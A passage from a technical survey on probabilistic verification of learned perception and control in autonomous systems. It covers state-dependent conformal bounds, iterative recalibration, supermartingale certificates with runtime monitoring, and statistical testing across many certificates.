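⊢_0   s ~ D₀; run   :  true  ⟹  if every estimate was within C, then ok
⊢_α   s ~ D₀; run   :  true  ⟹  ok
```

The index in the middle line is 0 if the vehicle's motion is deterministic. Otherwise, the world model's contribution to the error bound is added. In the proof, α is counted once for the whole run rather than at every step.

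However, the top line concerns only one controller, one distribution of starting states and one length of run, so it can't be reused in another program. If the vehicle stayed in its lane in all 459 runs, statistical model checking certifies the same 1% with the same confidence, without the error bound or any proof about the dynamics. The error bound becomes useful when the engineer wants to know more than whether the recorded runs succeeded, for example how close the vehicle can get to the edge of the lane, because the same bound supports every conclusion that follows from bounded errors.

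A single C also has to cover the largest error in the run. If the camera is off by a metre in one bend and by ten centimetres elsewhere, the proof must allow for an error of a metre everywhere.

### Bounds that differ between regions

Two papers from 2025 therefore make the bound depend on the system's state. *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Waite, Geng et al., 2025) divides the state space into M regions. A run's score in each region is its largest perception error there. Each region's bound has a miss rate of α/M, so by the union bound, every error in the run stays within its region's bound with probability at least 1 − α.

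A reachability tool then does the deterministic part of the proof. It uses a set of starting states, the known equations of motion and the error bounds to compute a set of possible states for each step. If the errors stay within the bounds, each set is certain to contain the actual state at that step, so the run is safe if none of the sets contains an unsafe state.

Dividing α among regions instead of steps greatly reduces the number of calibration runs needed. The experiments use the mountain car from the previous section, with 90 steps and α = 0.05. A union bound over the 90 steps needs at least 1,799 calibration runs, but only 1,500 are available. A union bound over the seven regions needs 139.

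Waite and colleagues choose the region boundaries with a genetic algorithm, which keeps the better half of a population of candidate partitions, recombines them and adds random changes. The algorithm favours small bounds in regions that the car visits often and early, because the reachability tool's overestimates accumulate over time. It uses 500 runs that are not reused for calibration. This separation matters because choosing boundaries to make the errors in certain runs look small would make those runs unrepresentative of new ones.

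A convolutional network estimates the car's position from blurred images, while the controller receives the true velocity. The track is 1.8 units long. With a separate bound for each of seven regions, the reachable set is at most 0.115 units wide over the 90 steps. The maximum width is 0.939 with a single bound for the whole state space, and 0.225 with an earlier method by Cleaveland and colleagues that varies the bound with time instead of position.

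*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) also lets the algorithm choose how to divide α among regions. A region with a few extreme errors can get a larger share, so more of those errors can fall outside its bound. The paper's second benchmark is a one-tenth-scale racing car that takes a corner using laser distance readings. In the table, coverage is the share of 2,000 fresh runs whose errors all stayed within the bounds.

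| Benchmark and type of bound | Total size of the reachable sets | Coverage (target 95%) | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car, seven regions | 4.360 | 95.2% | 256 hours |
| Mountain car, bounds by time | 5.508 | 94.2% | 48 hours |
| Racing car, nine regions | 2.456 m² | 97.5% | 213 hours |
| Racing car, bounds by time | 2.469 m² | 94.6% | 196 hours |

On the mountain car, using regions shrinks the sets by a fifth, but the computation takes five times as long because a set that straddles a boundary must be followed separately for each region. On the racing car, the sets are nearly the same size, and the verified distance from the wall increases by about 1 cm, to 21 cm. The coverage of 97.5% shows that the union bound over regions is loose here, since runs that exceed one region's bound often exceed another's too. Choosing the shares of α freely makes no difference on the mountain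 car with seven regions and reduces the racing car's total area from 2.498 to 2.456 m².

The racing car's controller always steers fully left or fully right, so the tool must follow both options whenever the sign of the estimate is uncertain. To limit the number of branches, Geng and colleagues merge similar ones into a single set that encloses them. With at most 25 branches per step, the calculation takes 49 hours and verifies a distance of only 9 centimetres from the wall.

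Both papers state their guarantee as a probability over the starting state and the perception noise, with the calibration data fixed. The ordinary quantile they use gives that guarantee only on average over calibration sets. With seven equal shares and 1,500 runs that all visit every region, each bound is the tenth-largest score in its region. Being 99% confident that all seven bounds are valid would require using the second-largest score instead. The square-root correction would give no finite bound here, because it pushes the quantile level above 100%.

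The guarantee is also weak for regions that few runs reach, because it limits the probability that a run both enters a region and exceeds the bound there. If fewer than 0.7% of runs enter one of the seven regions, the errors in it could exceed the bound on every visit.

### When the bound changes how others behave

All of these results require calibration runs with the same controller that the vehicle will use. This is a problem if the controller takes the bound into account. Suppose a car passing a pedestrian predicts the pedestrian's path, adds a calibrated radius r for prediction errors, and plans a route that stays at least r away from the predicted path. With a smaller r, the car drives closer, and the pedestrian reacts by moving differently. The recordings used to calibrate r came from encounters with a different plan, so they are no longer exchangeable with the new encounters.

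Binny and Dixit respond by repeating the calibration. They run the controller, calibrate on the resulting encounters, update the controller with the new bounds, and continue until the bounds stop changing. They prove that this converges if the product of two constants is below 1. The first limits how much the distribution of encounters changes when the bounds change, and the second limits how much the calibrated bound changes when the distribution does. In simulations with two and three interacting agents, they report success rates up to 9.6% higher than those of other conformal methods.

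Their intended guarantee applies to the final controller, once the distribution has settled. Their condition on the calibrated bound is stronger than it looks. They measure changes in the distribution by the Wasserstein distance, the average distance probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other, and say that the constant in this condition is at most 1 under mild assumptions. But suppose the prediction error is 0 in 95% of encounters and 10 metres in the rest, so the 95% quantile is 0. If the error rises to 10 metres in another 0.1% of encounters, the distribution moves by only 0.01 metres, but the quantile jumps to 10 metres.

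Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, want every intermediate controller to be safe as well. They use adversarially robust conformal prediction, which enlarges the threshold to cover any disturbance of the new data up to a given size. Here the disturbance is the pedestrian's reaction to the change of plan. They assume that if the car changes its control inputs by at most d, and everything random about the pedestrian stays the same, then the pedestrian's path shifts by at most S·d at any moment, for a known constant S. If q is the calibrated radius under the old plan, the new radius must therefore satisfy

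```
r_new  ≥  q + S · (largest difference between the old and new control inputs)
```

The proof compares two runs that use the same random draws, as the argument about the expert driver did in the previous section. The allowance increases the radius and leaves the failure index at α, whereas the conversions by density ratio and total variation raise the index instead.

The new plan depends on r_new, so the inequality has r_new on both sides. One can solve it by a numerical search. If the planner also changes its inputs by at most a fixed multiple of the change in radius, there is a formula. Let κ be S times that multiple. Then

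```
r_new  =  (q + κ·r) / (1 + κ)     if q ≤ r
r_new  =  (q − κ·r) / (1 − κ)     if q > r
```

where r is the old radius and κ has to be below 1. In an experiment with κ = 0.6, a drone starts with r = 8 metres and measures q = 1.31 metres. The formula gives 3.82 metres. The radius has then shrunk by 4.18 metres, the other drones' paths can shift by at most 0.6 times as much, which is 2.51 metres, and 1.31 + 2.51 = 3.82.

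As a premise, the result is a triple with index α for the run under the new plan, true with confidence 1 − δ. It also assumes that the starting radius is safe for the first plan and that S limits how much people react, and the old recordings cannot test either assumption. A tiny difference in the car's speed may determine whether a pedestrian steps into the road or waits, and the two paths are soon metres apart. Only a very large S would cover this case, if any S does.

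Worst-case constants can be too large to be useful, even for smooth reactions. In the paper's first simulation, the pedestrian moves away from the car, and moves faster when the car is close. If the two always stay at least the required 0.8 units apart, the worst-case rates give an S of about 45 after 50 steps. A change of 0.1 in the car's velocity would then require an allowance of 4.5 units, although the repulsion can move the pedestrian at most 5 units in total. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues allow S to be estimated from data instead, but the guarantee then depends on the estimate being high enough.

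In this simulation, the target coverage was 90% and the car repeated each plan 1,000 times before the next update. With the allowance, the radius settled at about 0.78 and coverage stayed on target. When the car recalibrated after each update without the allowance, the share of pedestrians who stayed within the radius fell to nearly zero in the early rounds and recovered once the radius had settled. When the car kept its first calibration, the radius was about 0.54 and coverage fell to nearly zero.

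The drone experiment, in which one drone flew among five others, is less informative about safety because no collisions occurred under any of the four methods tested, including those without an allowance. The drone's radius shrank from 8 metres to about 1 metre by the fifth update, which let it make faster progress. The radius did settle, but the convergence theorem doesn't apply here because it requires κ below 1/3 and the experiment used κ = 0.6.

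The drone also calibrates a radius for each of its five neighbours and uses the largest, which is meant to ensure safety for all of them at once. But if each neighbour stays within that radius with probability 90%, the union bound only guarantees a 50% probability that all five do. Using the largest error among the five as the score of a run would fix this.

Each update uses new data, and its confidence guarantee has its own failure probability δ of 5%, so the union bound on the probability of any failure over twenty updates reaches 1. Reducing δ to 0.25% per update brings the bound back to 5%. With 1,000 runs per update, this raises the quantile level from 93.9% to 95.5%.

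### Errors in a learned model of the dynamics

The same circularity arises when the calibrated quantity is the error of a learned world model. A control barrier function h assigns a number to each state and is non-negative exactly on the safe states. At every moment, the controller makes the smallest change to a nominal input that keeps h from falling too fast according to the learned model, with a margin r for the model's error. If the error stays below r throughout a run, the run stays safe.

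One could calibrate r by recording runs and scoring each by its largest model error. But the recordings come from an earlier controller, and the controller with margin r drives the system differently. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which this difference invalidates the guarantee. In the learned model, the state x changes at rate u, the control input. The true rate is −(1 + x)u, in the opposite direction. States with x ≥ 0 are safe, and the starting state is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

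Suppose the calibration runs use the constant input −1 for one unit of time. Then x only grows, every run is safe, and the model error stays below about 6.2 in 90% of runs. If h(x) = x and h may fall at a rate of at most h, a controller that uses 6.2 as its error margin must choose u ≥ 6.2 − x. Such an input moves the state away from the boundary in the model, but it moves the real state across the boundary, and every run becomes unsafe within 0.14 units of time.

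Their repair reuses the idea from 2025. It adds a budget to the measured error to cover how much that error can grow when the controller changes, and derives the budget from the sensitivity of the closed loop's trajectories. They analyse when the updates converge and demonstrate this in three case studies. They regard conformal policy control, another 2026 approach, as conceptually related because it deals with how far a policy update changes the distribution while the controller satisfies its constraints.

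Such methods require the model error to grow more slowly than the margin, but in the example it grows faster. At the boundary, a controller with margin r applies the input r, which makes the model error 2r. A larger margin only makes the controller push harder in the wrong direction, so the engineer has to learn a better model before calibration can help.

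## Learned supermartingales as loop invariants for unbounded time

The vehicle's program stops after T steps, and the bounds on its failure probability so far have depended on T. Without a time limit, adding failure indices gives no useful bound, because any positive constant index per step eventually adds up to 1.

Sometimes the probability of failure over unlimited time has no bound below 1. Suppose that from every state in the lane, gusts of wind push the vehicle out within the next 100 steps with probability at least one in a billion. The probability of staying in the lane for n blocks of 100 steps is then at most (1 − 10⁻⁹)ⁿ, which tends to 0, so the vehicle eventually leaves the lane with probability 1. A bound below 1 requires the risk to shrink as the run goes on, for example because the system drifts away from danger or because the run ends at a destination.

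A random walk is a simple example of such drift. Its position x starts at 2, and at each step it rises by 1 with probability 0.4 or falls by 1 with probability 0.6. Position 10 is unsafe. From position 9, the next step reaches 10 with probability 0.4, so a constant index for all safe positions must be at least 0.4, and the sum of the indices exceeds 1 after three steps. Yet most runs drift downwards and never come near 10.

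### A function that does not rise on average

A supermartingale certificate is a function V that assigns a number to each state and meets three conditions:

```
V(s) ≥ 0                          for every state s
V(s) ≥ 1                          for every unsafe state s
average of V(s')  ≤  V(s)         for every safe state s, where s' is the next state
```

*Quantitative Verification with Neural Networks* (Abate, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) proves that V(s) is then an upper bound on the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state from s. Until a run becomes unsafe, the values of V along it form a supermartingale, a sequence of random values in which the expected next value never exceeds the current one.

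For the walk, the function 1.5ˣ keeps its average exactly:

```
0.4 · 1.5^(x+1) + 0.6 · 1.5^(x−1)  =  1.5^x · (0.6 + 0.4)  =  1.5^x
```

Dividing by 1.5¹⁰ gives a certificate that equals 1 at position 10. At position 2 it equals 1.5⁻⁸, so the probability that a walk starting there ever reaches 10 is at most 3.9%.

The bound follows from Ville's inequality, which *Quantitative Verification of Omega-regular Properties in Probabilistic Programming* (2025) also lists under the name Doob's nonnegative supermartingale inequality. If M is a non-negative supermartingale that starts at M₀, then for every c > 0

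```
Pr[ M ever reaches c or more ]  ≤  M₀ / c
```

We can prove this by freezing M the first time it reaches c. The frozen sequence still cannot rise on average, so its mean after n steps is at most M₀. Runs that have reached c contribute at least c times their probability to that mean, so the probability of reaching c within n steps is at most M₀/c. This bound does not depend on n, so it holds for unlimited time.

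The 3.9% is exact if the walk can fall forever. If the walk stops for good at 0, the true probability is 2.2%. If a step down from 0 leaves it at 0 and it keeps going, it eventually reaches 10 with probability 1, and 1.5ˣ is no longer a certificate because its average rises from 1 to 1.2 after a step from 0.

The function must also be non-negative. For a fair walk, the average value of x/10 stays constant and the function equals 1 at position 10, which would suggest a 20% risk of reaching 10 from position 2. The true risk is 100%, and the argument fails because x/10 can become negative. *A Weakest Pre-Expectation Semantics for Mixed-Sign Expectations* (2017) develops loop rules for functions that take both signs, which require more complicated rules.

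### The same inequality as a loop rule

The first section defined F_k(s), the probability of failure within k steps, by averaging over the next state. Suppose F_(k−1) is at most V everywhere on the safe states. Then

```
F_k(s)  =  average of [ 1 if s' is unsafe, otherwise F_(k−1)(s') ]
        ≤  average of V(s')
        ≤  V(s)
```

Since F₀ is 0, every F_k is at most V by induction, and so is their limit, the probability of ever failing. This is the invariant rule for loops in expectation-based logic. The weakest preexpectation of the loop is the smallest function that solves the recursion, and any non-negative function that the recursion does not increase is an upper bound on it. Abate and colleagues prove their theorem this way, without using Ville's inequality.

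A checked certificate can therefore enter a program proof without any conversion. Since a loop with no time limit may never end, we let the vehicle's loop stop only when the vehicle leaves its lane:

```
⊢_β   while safe(s) do { est ← net(o); a ← ctrl(est); (s, o) ~ W(s, a) }
      :  V(s, o) ≤ β  ⟹  false
```

With the postcondition "false", every run that ends counts as a failure, so β bounds the probability of ever leaving the lane. One certificate gives such a triple for each β. The aHL loop rule requires a maximum number of passes, so a proof in aHL must import the triple as an axiom. In the credit logic Eris, the triple can be proved within the loop. V(s, o) credits are available before each pass, and because the expected value of V does not rise, they are enough to cover the new value of V after the random draw. V is at least 1 in an unsafe state, so the full credit required there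 is available.

Reversing the inequality does not give a rule for lower bounds. For the walk, the constant function 1 equals its own average at every step, but the walk fails with probability only 0.039. *Aiming Low Is Harder* (2019) gives extra conditions that make lower bounds valid. For example, it is enough that the functions are bounded and the loop ends with probability 1. The walk's loop does not meet the second condition because it ends only if the walk reaches 10. A lemma quoted in *A new rule for almost-certain termination of probabilistic- and demonic programs* (2016) corrects for this by subtracting the probability that the loop never ends, which gives the correct value of 1 − 0.961 = 0.039. Lower bounds matter when the proof has to show that the vehicle arrives somewhere.

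### Lyapunov, barrier and reach-avoid functions

Control engineers have long used similar functions for systems without randomness. A Lyapunov function V decreases at every step, so the system can never move from a state where V is at most some level to one where V is above it. A barrier function uses a level in the same way to separate the starting states from the unsafe ones. Both give triples with index 0. Noise can increase V in a single step, so a stochastic barrier function is only required not to increase on average, and Ville's inequality bounds the probability of crossing the level. In a neural barrier or Lyapunov function, a network computes V. The control barrier function in the previous section used the opposite sign convention, with high values for safe states.

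*Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2022) adds a target set that the system must reach. Its reach-avoid supermartingale V must fall by at least a fixed positive amount on average at every step until the system reaches the target. V must also be at most 1 at the start and at least 1/(1 − p) on unsafe states. Since V cannot fall below 0, eventually either the system reaches the target or V reaches 1/(1 − p). By Ville's inequality, V reaches that level with probability at most 1 − p, so the system reaches the target safely with probability at least p.

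Dropping the target and the strict decrease from the definition gives a stochastic barrier function. Dropping the unsafe set instead gives a ranking supermartingale, which proves that the system reaches its target with probability 1. For safety with index 0, the level 1/(1 − p) would be infinite, and *Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs* (Mallik and Žikelić, 2026) recommends an ordinary barrier function that covers every possible run.

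For plain safety, a certificate always exists, because the exact failure probability meets all three conditions. It is hard to find a function close to this probability that a verifier can check. For reach-avoid properties, *Converse Barrier Certificates for Set-Based Stochastic Reach-Avoid Verification* (2026) proves under certain assumptions that a function satisfying barrier-like conditions with a discount factor exists whenever a guarantee holds uniformly over a compact set of starting states.

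### Guessing the function and checking it everywhere

Checking a proposed certificate is easier than finding one. *Neural Termination Analysis* (Giacobbe, Kroening and Parsert, 2021) uses this to prove that ordinary programs terminate. One of its examples is a loop that adds 1 to x as long as x is below y or below z. No linear function proves that this loop ends, but the sum ReLU(y − x) + ReLU(z − x) falls on every pass and never goes below 0. A network with two neurons learned the function from sample runs, and an SMT solver confirmed it for all inputs.

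Abate and colleagues apply the same idea to probabilistic programs:

1. Sample states and train a small network V, with penalties for values below 1 on unsafe states, for rising on average elsewhere, and for high values at the start.
2. Ask the SMT solver Z3 for any state that violates one of the conditions.
3. If Z3 finds one, add it to the samples and train again. If it proves that none exists, the certificate is valid.

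Training can be approximate without making the final bound unsound. In one version, for example, training estimates the average of V from sampled next states, but the check uses an exact expression for that average.

The table compares the neural bounds with those from linear certificates, for the training version that uses the program's code. Each neural bound is an average over the runs that succeeded, out of ten.

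| Program | Linear bound | Neural bound | Neurons | Learning and checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot that tends to move away from a hazard | 9.9% | 2.7% | 3 | 6 s + 4 s |
| Robot on a road beside a cliff | 45.5% | 5.9% | 4 | 21 s + 29 s |
| Loop whose fault rate rises partway | 18.2% | 13.6% | 3 and 1 | 13 s + 8 s |
| Loop with a constant fault rate | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1 | 4 s + 3 s |

Only the neural method found bounds on four of the seventeen benchmarks, and these were between 4% and 12%. The linear method took less than half a second whenever it worked.

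Even the better bounds can be very loose. The first robot starts at position 10 and moves up 1 or down 2 with equal probability, and positions above 100 are hazardous. The golden ratio φ ≈ 1.618 satisfies (φ + φ⁻²)/2 = 1, so the expected value of φˣ stays the same after each move, and the probability of reaching a hazardous position is at most φ⁻⁹¹, or about 10⁻¹⁹. A network with three ReLUs has only a few straight pieces, so it approximates such a steep curve badly.

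The certificate must also match the exact program. The printed code for the constant fault rate starts its counter at 0, which gives a true failure probability of 1.98%, above both reported bounds. Starting the counter at 1 would give 1.78%, which is consistent with both.

### Grids instead of solvers

Žikelić and colleagues learn the controller together with its certificate, using networks with two hidden layers of 128 neurons each. Instead of an SMT solver, they use a grid that covers the state space, and check a stricter condition at its points. Let τ be the mesh, the largest distance from any state to a grid point. A Lipschitz constant limits how fast a function can change, as a multiple of the change in its input. If L_f, L_π and L_V are the constants of the dynamics, the controller and the certificate, the condition at each grid point x is

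```
average of V at the next state  <  V(x) − τ · L_V · (L_f · (L_π + 1) + 1)
```

The subtracted term bounds how much the difference between the two sides can change between x and nearby states. The method bounds the average by dividing the noise into intervals, bounding V on each, and weighting these bounds by the intervals' probabilities. Training penalises large Lipschitz constants, because smaller ones allow a coarser grid.

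Within three hours, the method proved success probabilities of 93.3% for a two-dimensional linear system with limited control inputs, 92.1% for an inverted pendulum and 90.4% for a collision-avoidance task. The failure indices are therefore between 0.067 and 0.096 for runs of any length. A simpler method, which proved that the system reaches the target before checking safety, gave 83.4%, 47.9% and no result, respectively. When the controller was poorly trained and had to stay fixed, the original method found no certificate for any of the tasks. When the method could also adjust the controller, it proved 96.7% on the first task and 80.9% on collision avoidance, but still found no certificate for the pendulum.

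The number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 1,000 points per axis, a grid over two variables has a million points, and a grid over four has 10¹². Camera images have thousands of values, which is too many to grid, so the vehicle's certificate has to be a function of its physical state, and the camera network has to enter the proof in some other way.

High success probabilities also cause difficulty because they give V a large Lipschitz constant. For p = 0.999999, V has to rise from 1 to a million between the start and the unsafe set. The network in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* (2024) represents the logarithm of V instead, which only has to rise from 0 to 13.8 here. The logarithm of the walk's certificate is a straight line, which one neuron can represent.

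### A slightly wrong world model

Suppose the walk's true probability of stepping up is 0.42 instead of 0.4. The average of 1.5ˣ after a step is then 1.017 times its current value, so it is no longer a supermartingale and the 3.9% bound is false. Replacing the base 1.5 with 0.58/0.42, or about 1.38, repairs the certificate:

```
0.42 · 1.38 + 0.58 / 1.38  =  1        (with the unrounded base)
```

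The new bound is 1.38⁻⁸, or 7.6%. For smaller upward probabilities, the left side is below 1, so the same function covers every value up to 0.42, even if the probability changes within that range at each step. This is the worst-case reading of an interval world model, and it raises the bound by 3.7 percentage points here.

If the unknown probability p stays fixed, the certificate can depend on it. The function ((1 − p)/p)^(x−10) gives 3.9% at p = 0.4 and 7.6% at p = 0.42. Mallik and Žikelić call such functions parametric supermartingales. Like the coin's bias θ earlier, p becomes a variable that the program never changes, so existing definitions and proofs apply. Their tool searches for polynomial certificates and divides the parameter range into regions where the property provably holds, provably fails or remains undecided. For a walk with one unknown parameter, the tool decided at least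 87.5% of the range in 83 seconds with one solver and 154 seconds with another.

One of their printed certificates is wrong. In that example, the state moves at each step by a + u plus a uniform draw between −0.75 and 0.25, where an adversary picks a from 0 to 0.6 and u lies between −0.25 and −0.125. The certificate increases with the state. At a = 0.6 and u = −0.125, the state rises by 0.225 per step on average, so the certificate rises too. The conclusion that the state stays at or below 90 with probability at least 10% is also false, because an adversary who always picks 0.6 drives it past 90 almost every time. A proof that imports a certificate should check the conditions again, which takes only a line of arithmetic here.

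There is also a general bound on the damage. Suppose the true distribution of the next state is within total variation distance η of the model's. In the worst case, probability η moves from states where V is lowest to states where it is highest, so

```
true average of V  ≤  model's average of V  +  η · (max V − min V)
```

Capping V at 1 preserves all its conditions, so the added term is at most η. If V stays level on average in the model, it may rise on average by up to η per step in the real system, and the bound for T steps becomes V(s) + T·η. The same T·η term appears in the section on changed environments, and here too it grows without limit, so the bound is uninformative for unbounded time.

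A strict decrease in V can offset the model's error. If V falls on average by at least η times its range at every step in the model, it does not rise on average in the real system, and the original bound holds with no time limit. A non-negative function cannot fall by a fixed amount forever, so this only works for runs that end at a target. Suppose V starts at 0.01, equals 1 on unsafe states, and the vehicle needs 10,000 steps on average to reach its destination. V can then fall by at most 0.000001 per step, so η can be at most 0.000001.

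The bound is often too pessimistic because it uses the full range of V. With base 1.38, V falls in expectation by 1.3% of its current value at each step of the original walk. At position 9 this is a drop of 0.0095, so the general formula would require η to be at most 0.0095. The certificate still holds after the change from 0.4 to 0.42, where η = 0.02, because the walk can only move to neighbouring positions. The values of V at those positions differ by 0.66·V(x), so the change raises the expected next value of V by only 0.02 × 0.66, or 1.3%, of V(x).

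The proof can also treat the camera network's errors as model error. One checks the certificate assuming that every estimate is within half a metre. If the next estimate is worse than that with probability at most ε, whatever has happened so far, the distribution of the next state changes by at most ε in total variation. The certificate's strict decrease can then offset these errors, so the proof need not add ε for every step. As in the first section, an average error rate over test images does not establish the required bound on the probability of a bad estimate.

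### Watching the certificate at run time

No calculation at design time shows how wrong the model is on a real road. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests the decrease condition while the system runs. A single rise in V doesn't show that the condition has failed, since noise causes rises in a correct model too. The monitor therefore bets repeatedly that V will rise more than the condition allows on average. It starts with one unit of wealth and multiplies this at each step by a factor that depends on the stake and the observed change in V. As long as the condition holds, no betting strategy can increase the wealth on average, so the wealth is a non-negative supermartingale. By Ville's inequality, the probability that it ever reaches 1/δ is then at most δ. With δ = 0.05, the monitor raises an alarm when its wealth reaches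 20.

Missed violations have no such universal bound. In one benchmark, a controller that lost 5% of its strength violated the condition at every step, but none of the three monitors detected this in more than 19 of 50 runs. When the loss was 20%, all three raised an alarm in every run, after a median of 1,349 to 2,264 observations. Basing each bet on earlier observations from nearby states helps when the condition fails only in part of the state space. This strategy raised an alarm in 43% of the runs with learned controllers under changed conditions, compared with 11% for the other strategies.

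For the walk, a monitor can detect a model error much too late. If the true upward probability is 0.42 and the certificate is 1.5ˣ, a monitor betting the best fixed stake needs about 3,600 steps to reach a wealth of 20, while the runs that reach position 10 take 50 steps on average. A monitor is more useful for a fleet, where evidence from many runs can show that the model is wrong before most of the vehicles encounter the problem.

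### Certificates checked only on samples

If the dynamics are unknown or the networks are too large to verify, engineers may instead check the certificate's conditions at random states. If they find no violation, they get the usual ε–δ statement, called "probably approximately correct" (PAC). By the earlier calculation, 69,075 states without a violation give 99.9% confidence that at most 0.01% of states, weighted by the sampling distribution, violate the conditions. But the vehicle may spend all its time in those states, for example if they form a thin strip along the middle of the lane. V could then rise on average at every step, and Ville's inequality would not apply.

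A proof that uses such a certificate has to bound how often the loop visits the bad states. If the probability of visiting one is at most Lε at each step, where L is the density ratio from the section on changed environments, the failure bound over T steps is V(s) + T·L·ε. This bound grows with T, so the guarantee is again useful only for a limited time. Accordingly, *PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems* (2025), which assumes that neither the dynamics nor the disturbances are known, guarantees safety only for the next step.

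More is possible if the dynamics are known and only the disturbance distribution has to come from data. *PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions* (2026) considers this case, and one of its approaches requires the barrier condition to hold for every sampled disturbance. A new disturbance may still violate the condition with small probability ε, and these probabilities again add up over T steps.

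The guarantee can cover unlimited time if the data establish the average decrease at all states simultaneously. Suppose the walk's upward probability is unknown but is the same at every position and every step. We record 8,635 steps, and 40% go up. By Hoeffding's inequality, the true probability is at most 0.42 with 99.9% confidence. The certificate with base 0.58/0.42 is then valid at every position, so with the same confidence, the probability that the walk ever reaches 10 is at most 7.6%. The probability δ that the confidence bound fails counts only once, and there is no error level ε that accumulates over time. *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* (2026) presents what it describes as the first PAC framework for barrier certificates with infinite-time guarantees under unknown disturbance distributions. Earlier sampling methods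 for stochastic systems typically also needed Lipschitz constants for the dynamics and the barrier function, which are hard to obtain when the dynamics are a black box.

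## Many statistical certificates drawn from the same data

The certificate for the random walk with an unknown upward probability relied on a single confidence bound, so its δ counted once. A proof about the whole vehicle may need dozens of statistical certificates, and engineers will often get them all from the same recorded drives. They then have to track how many tests have used those recordings and who has seen the results.

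### A program logic that remembers tests

*Sound and Relatively Complete Belief Hoare Logic for Statistical Hypothesis Testing Programs* (Kawamoto, Sato and Suenaga, 2022) introduces a logic for programs that analyse data. A hypothesis test starts from a null hypothesis, which the analyst hopes to refute. The test returns a p-value, the probability of getting data at least as extreme as those observed if the null hypothesis is true.

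In belief Hoare logic, the program's state includes a history of every test run on each dataset. A typical triple looks like this:

```
{ y comes from a normal population; φ may be true; no test has run }
      p ← test(y)
{ belief in φ with p-value p; one test has run on y }
```

"Belief in φ with p-value p" means the analyst knows that at least one of three things is true: φ holds, the sample is unlucky to the degree p measures, or the population doesn't meet the test's requirements. The definition also requires the test history to contain exactly the tests that support the claim. If a program runs two tests and reports only the smaller p-value, the proof fails because the history contains two tests and the claim covers only one. The analyst can still claim "φ₁ or φ₂", with a p-value of at most p₁ + p₂.

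For "φ₁ and φ₂", the logic uses the smaller of the two p-values, which is too low for a safety proof. The smaller p-value bounds the probability of such results when both null hypotheses are true, but the claim is false if even one of them is true. Suppose drugs 1 and 2 work equally well, drug 3 does nothing, and the claim is that drug 1 differs from both. The p-value for drugs 1 and 2 falls below 0.05 in 5% of trials. If the p-value for drugs 1 and 3 is one in a million, the logic gives the false claim a p-value of one in a million. The larger p-value would be correct.

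*StatWhy* (Kawamoto, Kobayashi and Suenaga, 2024) turns the logic into a tool for OCaml programs. The programmer annotates each program with the requirements of its tests and the intended conclusion, and an SMT solver checks the program against these annotations. The tool detects missing requirements, such as a normal population, and the wrong variant of a test, such as a one-tailed test without prior knowledge that rules out the other direction. It also detects uncorrected multiple comparisons and selective reporting. Checking a program with two to ten hypotheses takes about nine seconds. StatWhy assumes that the code of each test is correct, and the analyst must judge whether the population is normal.

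The history contains only tests that ran. Suppose a program compares the averages of two equally large datasets and tests only the dataset whose average is further from zero. The comparison doesn't count as a test, so the rules allow the uncorrected p-value. But if both true averages are zero and the variances are equal, that p-value falls below 0.05 in 9.75% of cases.

Neither the logic nor the tool bounds the probability that a program fails. Their triples have no failure index, and a p-value is calculated on the assumption that the null hypothesis is true. For the vehicle, the null hypothesis could be that the network's error rate exceeds 0.001. The 4,603 error-free test images in the first section then give a p-value just under 0.01. This p-value plays the role of δ and is not part of an aHL proof.

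### Certificates fixed in advance

Suppose engineers want 40 certificates with ε = 0.001 from one dataset, and a total δ of 0.01. They fix the networks, the properties and the pass mark, which is no errors at all, before anyone looks at the data. By the union bound, it is enough to give each certificate a δ of 0.01/40:

```
0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.01 / 40        so        n = 8,290
```

A single certificate takes 4,603 samples, and the other 39 require only 3,687 more. All 40 tests can use the same images because the union bound doesn't need independence. If the tests were independent, as ScenicProver in the next section assumes of its evidence, they would save fewer than five samples. The error levels still add up, so if the vehicle relies on all 40 certificates at every step, they add 0.04 to the failure index per step.

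Even the extra 3,687 samples are unnecessary if the proof needs all 40 certificates and the engineers claim nothing unless all 40 tests pass. If the joint claim is false, at least one component has an error rate above 0.001. That component passes with probability at most 1%, so all 40 pass with probability at most 1%, and 4,603 samples are enough. The same reasoning makes the larger p-value correct for "and". This reasoning does not apply if the engineers may use whichever certificates passed, since 40 bad components could then produce at least one false certificate with probability up to 40%. It also does not apply to limits calculated from the data, such as the intervals of a learned world model, because the engineers use these limits whatever their values turn out to be.

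### When a result influences the next test

All of this assumes that nobody chose a network after seeing how an earlier one did on the same data. A fixed network with an error rate above ε passes with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, but this bound does not apply to a network chosen using the test data.

The simplest repair is to count the networks that the engineers could have tested. Suppose they learn only whether each network passed. The first network is fixed, the second is one of two, depending on whether the first passed, and the third is one of four. Over 20 tests, there are 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2¹⁹ = 1,048,575 possible networks. Training may involve random choices, as long as they are independent of the test data. In principle, one could then list all these networks before drawing the data, so the union bound covers them all. With a total δ of 0.01, the 20 tests need 18,459 samples.

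*Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci* (Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues, 2019) uses this argument in a system that automatically tests every new version of a model. To measure accuracy to within five percentage points for 32 versions, with 99.99% reliability, the system needs 2,536 samples if the developers don't see the results and 6,279 if they see whether each version passes. For accuracy to within one point, it needs 63,381 and 156,956 samples respectively. The number of possible histories doubles with each pass-or-fail result, but the sample size depends only on the logarithm of that number.

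Renggli and colleagues also describe an arrangement that needs less test data, in which a test set is retired as soon as a model passes. Every earlier result must then have been "fail", so 20 tests have only 20 possible histories.

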